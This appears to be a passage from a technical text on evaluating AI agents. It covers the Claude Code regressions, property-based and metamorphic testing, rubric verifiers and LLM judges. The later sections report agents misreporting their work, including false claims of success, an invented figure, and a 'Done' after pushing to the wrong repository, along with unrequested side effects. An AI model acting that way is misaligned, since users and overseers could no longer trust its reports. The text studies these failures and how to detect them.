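Regressions can also reach users when a company does evaluate its agent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, attributes a month of complaints about its coding agent to three separate changes:

| Change | In effect | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort, from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Users found the agent less intelligent |
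| Clearing old reasoning when a user resumes a session after an hour or more | March 26 to April 10 | A bug kept clearing it on every later turn, which made the agent forgetful and repetitive |
| An instruction to be brief | April 16 to April 20 | Coding quality fell |

Anthropic's evaluations did not at first reproduce the problems that users reported. For the first change, the evaluations had shown that medium effort was slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks. Anthropic considered this a good trade, but many users disagreed. Statistical tests can measure a decline in capability, but they can't determine how large a decline users will accept for more speed.

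The bug in the second change passed human and automated code review, unit tests and end-to-end tests. It affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Running the usual tasks more often would not have helped unless some included a long pause. Because the fault was in ordinary code, a replay test could in principle have caught it without calling a model, by checking what reasoning the harness still sent several turns after the pause. When Anthropic later had Claude Opus 4.7 review the faulty change with all the relevant code, the model found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not.

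The third change told the model to use at most 25 words between tool calls and, unless the task needed more detail, at most 100 in its final response. Several weeks of testing had shown no regression. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the instructions to measure each line's effect and used a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction immediately.

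Anthropic doesn't report how many runs it used. Drops of this size are easy to miss. By the formula above, detecting a fall from 70% to 67% takes about 4,100 runs of each version. A team that runs many evaluations will also sometimes see a drop in one of them by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation here because both models showed a drop, and withdrawing the instruction was easy enough to justify acting on limited evidence.

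The complaints were also hard to interpret because the changes affected different groups of users at different times. Together, the changes looked like a broad but inconsistent decline, which Anthropic could not at first distinguish from normal variation in feedback. It has since committed to running a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to gradually releasing any change that might make the agent less capable. A gradual release lets the company compare users who have the change with users who don't have it yet, which can provide far more runs than a benchmark.

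## Checking work that has no fixed specification

To count an agent's successes, a developer must be able to recognise them. Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy a folder of receipts and write a one-page report on where she could spend less. Nobody can list the correct results beforehand, because many folder layouts and reports would be acceptable. Software testers call the difficulty of telling correct results from incorrect ones the oracle problem. It also affects research reports, website redesigns and most other work that people describe in a sentence or two.

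### What a program can still check

Some properties hold for every acceptable result, and a program can check those even if nobody knows what the best result looks like.

| Property | Check | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No file is lost | Compare the files' contents before and after | Whether the user can find them |
| Every figure in the report has a source | Look up the receipt the report names and the amount on it | Whether the amount supports the point |
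| The totals agree | Add up the receipts in each category | Whether each receipt is in the right category |
| The advice is sound | None | Everything |
| The user would approve | None | Everything |

Even "no file is lost" requires some interpretation. A program can compute a hash of each file, a short code that depends only on the contents, and compare the hashes from before and after the agent runs. If the two lists must match exactly, the check raises a false alarm when the agent deletes a second copy of the same receipt, which many users would want. If each original hash must appear at least once afterward, the check also passes when the agent deletes a backup that the user kept on purpose.

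### Rules that hold for every input

Property-based testing checks a rule on many generated inputs instead of comparing a few outputs with known answers. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, define it for a program f and a property P as a test that approximates

for every input x: if x is valid, then P(x, f(x)) is true.

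In property-based testing, a generator produces inputs, and an oracle checks whether each input and its output satisfy the property. Hypothesis, a Python library for this, tries 100 inputs by default. When an input violates the property, Hypothesis searches for a smaller one that also violates it.

Suppose the agent writes a script that sorts receipts into one folder per year. The test generates random folders, runs the script on each and checks that no file's contents have disappeared. The test fails on a folder with dozens of files, which Hypothesis reduces to two files from 2025, `shop/scan.pdf` and `travel/scan.pdf`. The script moves both into the same folder under the same name, so the second overwrites the first.

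Checking one property is often not enough. A test that a sorting function returns its numbers in order will pass even if the function drops some of them, so a second property has to compare the elements before and after sorting. The generator also has to produce inputs that trigger the fault. *PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a sorting function that loses numbers only when a list contains duplicates, which a generator that never repeats a number would miss.

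Agents can write these tests themselves. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025), an agent running Claude Opus 4.1 tested 100 Python packages and wrote 984 bug reports. The researchers reviewed 50 reports from the 80% that a model had ranked highest and judged 56% of them valid, which works out at about $10 per valid bug. One valid report showed that a NumPy function for drawing random numbers sometimes returned negative values from a distribution that has none. In other reports, the agent misunderstood what the developers intended. For example, it expected a function that calculates the date of Easter to always return a Sunday, but the maintainers said that other weekdays were intended in the function's Julian calendar mode.

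To measure how many bugs property-based tests miss, Jing and colleagues planted 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries and had models write tests from the documentation. The models found between 42.1% and 83.4% of the bugs. Such tests probably find a smaller share of ordinary bugs, because every planted bug broke a documented rule in a way that a generated input could expose.

Naziri and colleagues used the method on databases, compilers and other large programs and filed 180 bug reports. Forty-four duplicated other people's reports. Maintainers have confirmed 65 of the other 136, rejected three and not yet responded to the rest. The property came from the program's documentation in 78% of the tests. A user who asks for a tidy folder supplies no documentation, so somebody has to work out which properties matter.

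### Comparing one result with another

In metamorphic testing, the tester changes an input in a known way and checks how the output changes, which doesn't require knowing the correct answer for any single input. For example, sin(π − x) must equal sin(x). *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) traces the method to a 1998 proposal by T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu, and notes that one such relation can serve as the oracle for any number of generated tests.

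To test the spending report, the harness could shuffle the receipts, run the agent again and compare the totals. If the totals differ, at least one is wrong, whether the new order or the agent's randomness caused the difference. Matching totals could still both be wrong, for instance if the agent counted a refund as a purchase each time.

*LLMORPH* (2026) describes a tool that automates such tests for language models and implements 36 of 191 known relations. Other relations suit agents that work with files and accounts. *Not as Sweet by Another Name* (2026) tests whether converting a document to another file format changes the substance of the result. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) requires two wordings of the same request to lead to the same final state, such as the same booked meeting. This would be too strict for the receipts, because two different folder layouts can both be good. A weaker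 relation, requiring both runs to keep every file, would still work.

Differential testing gives two implementations the same input and compares their outputs. *DiffTestGen* (2026) describes it as especially useful when no oracle is available. In Naziri and colleagues' study, 41% of the oracles compared an output with that of another run or implementation. One test in the study used another library to recalculate the results of a function that averages numbers across groups of processors.

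For a website redesign, the two implementations are the old site and the new one. A program can follow every link and submit every form on both. If an order form no longer sends the order, that is almost certainly a regression, but a missing page could be a mistake or intentional, so a person still has to judge the differences. Comparing the answers of two models is less reliable, because models tend to fail on the same requests, as they did in BOBA-Bench.

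### Splitting a judgement into items

A rubric replaces one broad question, such as whether the agent did a good job, with a list of narrower criteria. A model acting as judge can then score each criterion from the record of the run. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes such a judge, the Universal Verifier, built for agents that operate web browsers.

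Many of the early errors came from the rubrics. For a request to find a live music event and songs by its artists, a model added criteria for ticket information and links that nobody had asked for. When criteria depended on each other, the agent lost points several times for one mistake. In one task, the agent had to find the net worth of the boy band member with the longest surname, and it chose Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick. The improved rubric deducts points for choosing the wrong member but not for then reporting Timberlake's net worth. When one model call both wrote and scored the rubric, it tended to write criteria that the agent had already met, so the verifier now writes the rubric before it is given the run.

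The verifier gives two scores. The process score measures how well the agent worked:

process score = points earned / points available, counting only the criteria that apply.

If the user asks for organic blueberries, or ordinary ones if the shop has no organic ones, only one of the two criteria will apply. The outcome score is a yes-or-no judgment of whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. An agent that finds the right product but can't buy it without a login can get full marks for process and still fail on outcome.

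Agents also sometimes reach the right outcome through a faulty procedure. When *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) stopped counting these runs as successes, GPT-5's success rate on retail tasks fell from 79% to 58%, and a Mistral model's fell from 68% to 16%.

For each criterion, the Universal Verifier selects the most relevant screenshots from the whole run. It scores the rubric once from the agent's text alone and once with the screenshots, which helps reveal invented claims, such as one agent's report of a 6.2% improvement when the page showed 2.8%. A separate pass looks for side effects that the rubric does not cover. For example, an agent asked only to compare shipping costs for a sensor also added it to the cart. These checks take many model calls, 65 for one typical run with 47 screenshots.

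Rosset and colleagues compared the verifier's outcome scores with human labels on two sets of runs, alongside two earlier judges, WebVoyager and WebJudge.

| Judge | Failed runs accepted, 140 internal runs | Failed runs accepted, 106 external runs | Successful runs rejected, internal | Successful runs rejected, external |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager with GPT-4o | 45% | 60% | 24% | 12% |
| WebVoyager with GPT-5.2 | 10% | 28% | 44% | 18% |
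| WebJudge with o4-mini | 22% | 40% | 33% | 12% |
| WebJudge with GPT-5.2 | 7% | 26% | 57% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier with GPT-5.2 | 1% | 8% | 32% | 31% |

The external runs are the better test, because Rosset and colleagues used the internal set while developing the verifier. The published rates imply that people judged only about one in six of the external runs successful. The verifier accepted only 8% of the runs that people judged failures, but failures were so common that they still made up more than a third of the runs it accepted. It also rejected nearly a third of the successful runs.

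The verifier agreed with human annotators about as often as the annotators agreed with each other. On Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, the verifier scored 0.58 on the external runs, and pairs of annotators scored 0.53 to 0.57. When the annotators then read the verifier's reasoning, they changed 34 of their outcome judgements, 31 of them from success to failure. In one case, an annotator had accepted the used Porsche that an agent chose as the cheapest meeting the user's conditions, but the search results showed a cheaper one. Some of the other changes may reflect deference to the verifier.

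Rosset and colleagues attribute the verifier's lead mainly to its design, since giving the older judges the same model closed only part of the gap. But elaborate designs don't always help. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared six judging methods on 931 runs by phone agents. A simple prompt with 48 screenshots matched or beat most of the purpose-built methods and reached 90.9% accuracy with Gemini 3 Flash. Human annotators agreed with each other 88.4% of the time. The study did not include the Universal Verifier, but it supports using the whole run, because accuracy rose by 2.4 to 7.0 points when the judge had 48 screenshots instead of only the last one.

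### How judges err without a reference answer

Judges do much worse when they have to work out what a correct result would be. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) gave models a bug report and an agent's patch, without tests or a reference solution, and compared their verdicts with the results of the project's tests. The patches came from 35 configurations of a coding agent on 250 tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

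| Judge | Failed patches accepted (median across agents) | Correct patches rejected (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 9.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 22.2% |

Some of the accepted failures may be correct patches that overly strict tests rejected. Even so, the pattern is a problem for anyone using a judge to compare two versions of an agent. Suppose a judge accepts 87% of correct patches and 66% of failed ones. If half of the old version's patches are correct, its judged success rate is 0.5 × 87% + 0.5 × 66% = 76.5%. Raising the true success rate from 50% to 60% would raise the judged rate only to 78.6%, so a 10-point improvement would look like one of about 2 points.

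Judges also accepted failed patches more often when a stronger agent had written them. On the same tasks, the acceptance rate was 21 to 26 points higher for the stronger half of the agents than for the weaker half. In the example, suppose the new version is no better but its failures are more convincing, so the judge accepts 76% of them. The judged rate would then rise to 81.5%, an apparent improvement of 5 points. In one real update to an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5, the success rate on the tests fell by 0.4 points, but the judged rate rose by 8.0 points with GPT-5 mini as the judge and by 9.6 with GPT-6 Sol.

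Correcting for the judge's known error rates can make this worse. The usual correction is

corrected rate = (judged rate − share of failures accepted) / (share of correct work accepted − share of failures accepted).

If the correction uses the judge's error rates on the old version, the new version's corrected rate would be (81.5 − 66) / (87 − 66), or about 74%, when the true rate is 50%. In Li's data, this correction increased the average error in comparisons between versions from 3.8 to 19.5 points. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) also concludes that a judge's error rates can't in general be carried over from one agent to another. A developer should therefore have people or tests check a random sample of the new version's work before each comparison.

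### Agents that report success falsely

The easiest way to judge whether an agent succeeded is to read its own report, but that report is often wrong. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 1,730 failed runs by customer service agents on τ²-bench. In 36% of them, the agent claimed success in its last message, for example by confirming a refund that was not in the database. The share ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which often reasoned, without checking, that the action must have worked.

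Model judges rarely recognised these false successes. Advani measured how often a judge gave a random false success a higher suspicion score than a random real one. Guessing would give 50%. Across five judges and several prompts, no combination exceeded 65%, even when the prompt included the full task specification. A simple classifier trained on word frequencies reached about 83% on new tasks, but about 67% when it was trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse.

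Advani also reports that if each method flags the 10% of runs it ranks as most suspicious, the classifier catches 72% of false successes and the best judge only 13%. This comparison is biased against the judge. The published figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of runs in the classifier's test but almost half in the judge's. Even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of its runs could therefore have caught only about a fifth of the false successes. Half of the classifier's flags were false alarms, so it is better suited to selecting runs for review than to blocking them.

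Advani's explanation is that confident closing messages mislead the judges. Li tested this on coding tasks by randomizing whether the judge saw the agent's final message. Seeing it did not significantly increase how often the judge accepted failed work. In Advani's tests, removing the message helped some judges, but none became reliable. The wording of the message is probably only part of the problem.

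Coding agents also overstate their work in ordinary use. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from real sessions against records of what the agents had done. In 37% of them, at least one claim was false or went beyond the evidence. Some errors were small, such as a wrong count of to-do items. Others hid unfinished work. One agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong repository, so the user's pull request was unchanged.

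Yang and colleagues also built a detector that uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a report with the record of the run. It found 87.0% of the unfaithful claims, and 90.9% of its alarms were justified. When the same model was given a one-sentence request to look for unfaithful claims, it found 59.7% of them, and 78.8% of its alarms were justified. These results are much better than those of Advani's judges, perhaps partly because the model is newer and the detector checks one claim at a time. The task is also easier in one respect, because Yang and colleagues' labels came from the same records that the detector reads, whereas Advani's depended on a database that the judges couldn't inspect.

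For the receipts, a validator can compare a claim such as "I sorted all 214 files and checked the totals" with the file list and the record of calls. This would show whether the agent did what it reported, but not whether the user will like the result.

### Writing more conditions, or leaving more to people

Researchers who favour formal methods want to turn more of each task into checkable conditions before work starts. In *Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a model writes a precondition and a postcondition for every step of a planned workflow. A program in Lean, a language for formal proofs, then checks that earlier steps establish what each later step needs. On 50 hard coding tasks and 100 questions about AI papers, workflows that passed this check outperformed those that failed it by 11.94% on average. Workflow design may explain the difference, since a well-designed workflow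 is more likely both to pass the check and to work. A model still judges conditions that have no formal definition.

PBT-Bench provides better evidence that explicit instructions help. Given an open-ended request to find a fault, Claude Opus 4.8 stopped after exposing one bug. When instructed to use Hypothesis and test the whole documented specification, it found 81.2% of the planted bugs. A controlled comparison showed that essentially all of the gain came from those instructions.

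The opposing view is that a list of conditions narrows the task to what its writers thought to measure, so people must judge the rest. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studies an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand. A model judge scored each conversation on a rubric of intent, brand voice and personalisation, and an automatic gate decided whether the conversation passed. In one batch of 100 conversations, the gate rejected none, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. Over the whole study, people found 30 recurring problems, and half belonged to categories missing from the rubric, such as keeping track of the cart or handling a customer who mentions a dairy allergy just before confirming an order.

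However, the judge had recorded many of these problems. In 220 conversations, it wrote 114 notes about faulty confirmations or carts, and 113 of them were under the rubric's brand voice category. None of the notes stopped a conversation from passing, because the gate depended only on crashes and a few fixed assertions. New rubric categories and a working connection to the gate would have helped, and both would have made the specification more complete. But nobody could have added those categories without first reading the conversations.

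People are imperfect oracles too. In Maaz and colleagues' study, two authors independently reviewed the same bug reports, and their agreement had a kappa of only 0.31 before they discussed their differences.

The evidence supports writing checks for things that no acceptable result may do, such as losing a file or emailing a stranger. But a result that passes every check may still be unacceptable. METR's maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed their tests. Human review is most valuable when it finds a kind of fault that the checks don't cover, because developers can then add a check for it.

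### Asking the user

The user knows some of the missing conditions, and the agent can ask for them. The most useful questions are those whose answers change a check. If the user says the agent may delete duplicates, the program only needs to find each hash once. If she wants the receipts sorted by year, the program can compare each receipt's date with its folder. If some receipts are business expenses, the report's totals should exclude them.

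Without such answers, the judge has to guess. If a user asks for a table through the booking site Resy, Rosset and colleagues' verifier may count a booking through OpenTable as a success, on the assumption that the user cares more about the table than the site. Some users would disagree, and one question beforehand would have settled it. But too many questions annoy users. In SABench, some agents asked when the request was already clear, while others acted on ambiguous requests without asking.

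Users also don't always know what they want until they see it, so the agent can show a concrete proposal, such as a list of every file's current and new location, before it moves anything. Once the user approves the list, it becomes an exact postcondition that an ordinary state check can verify. This works less well for the spending report, because a user who has read a draft carefully enough to approve it has already checked it herself.
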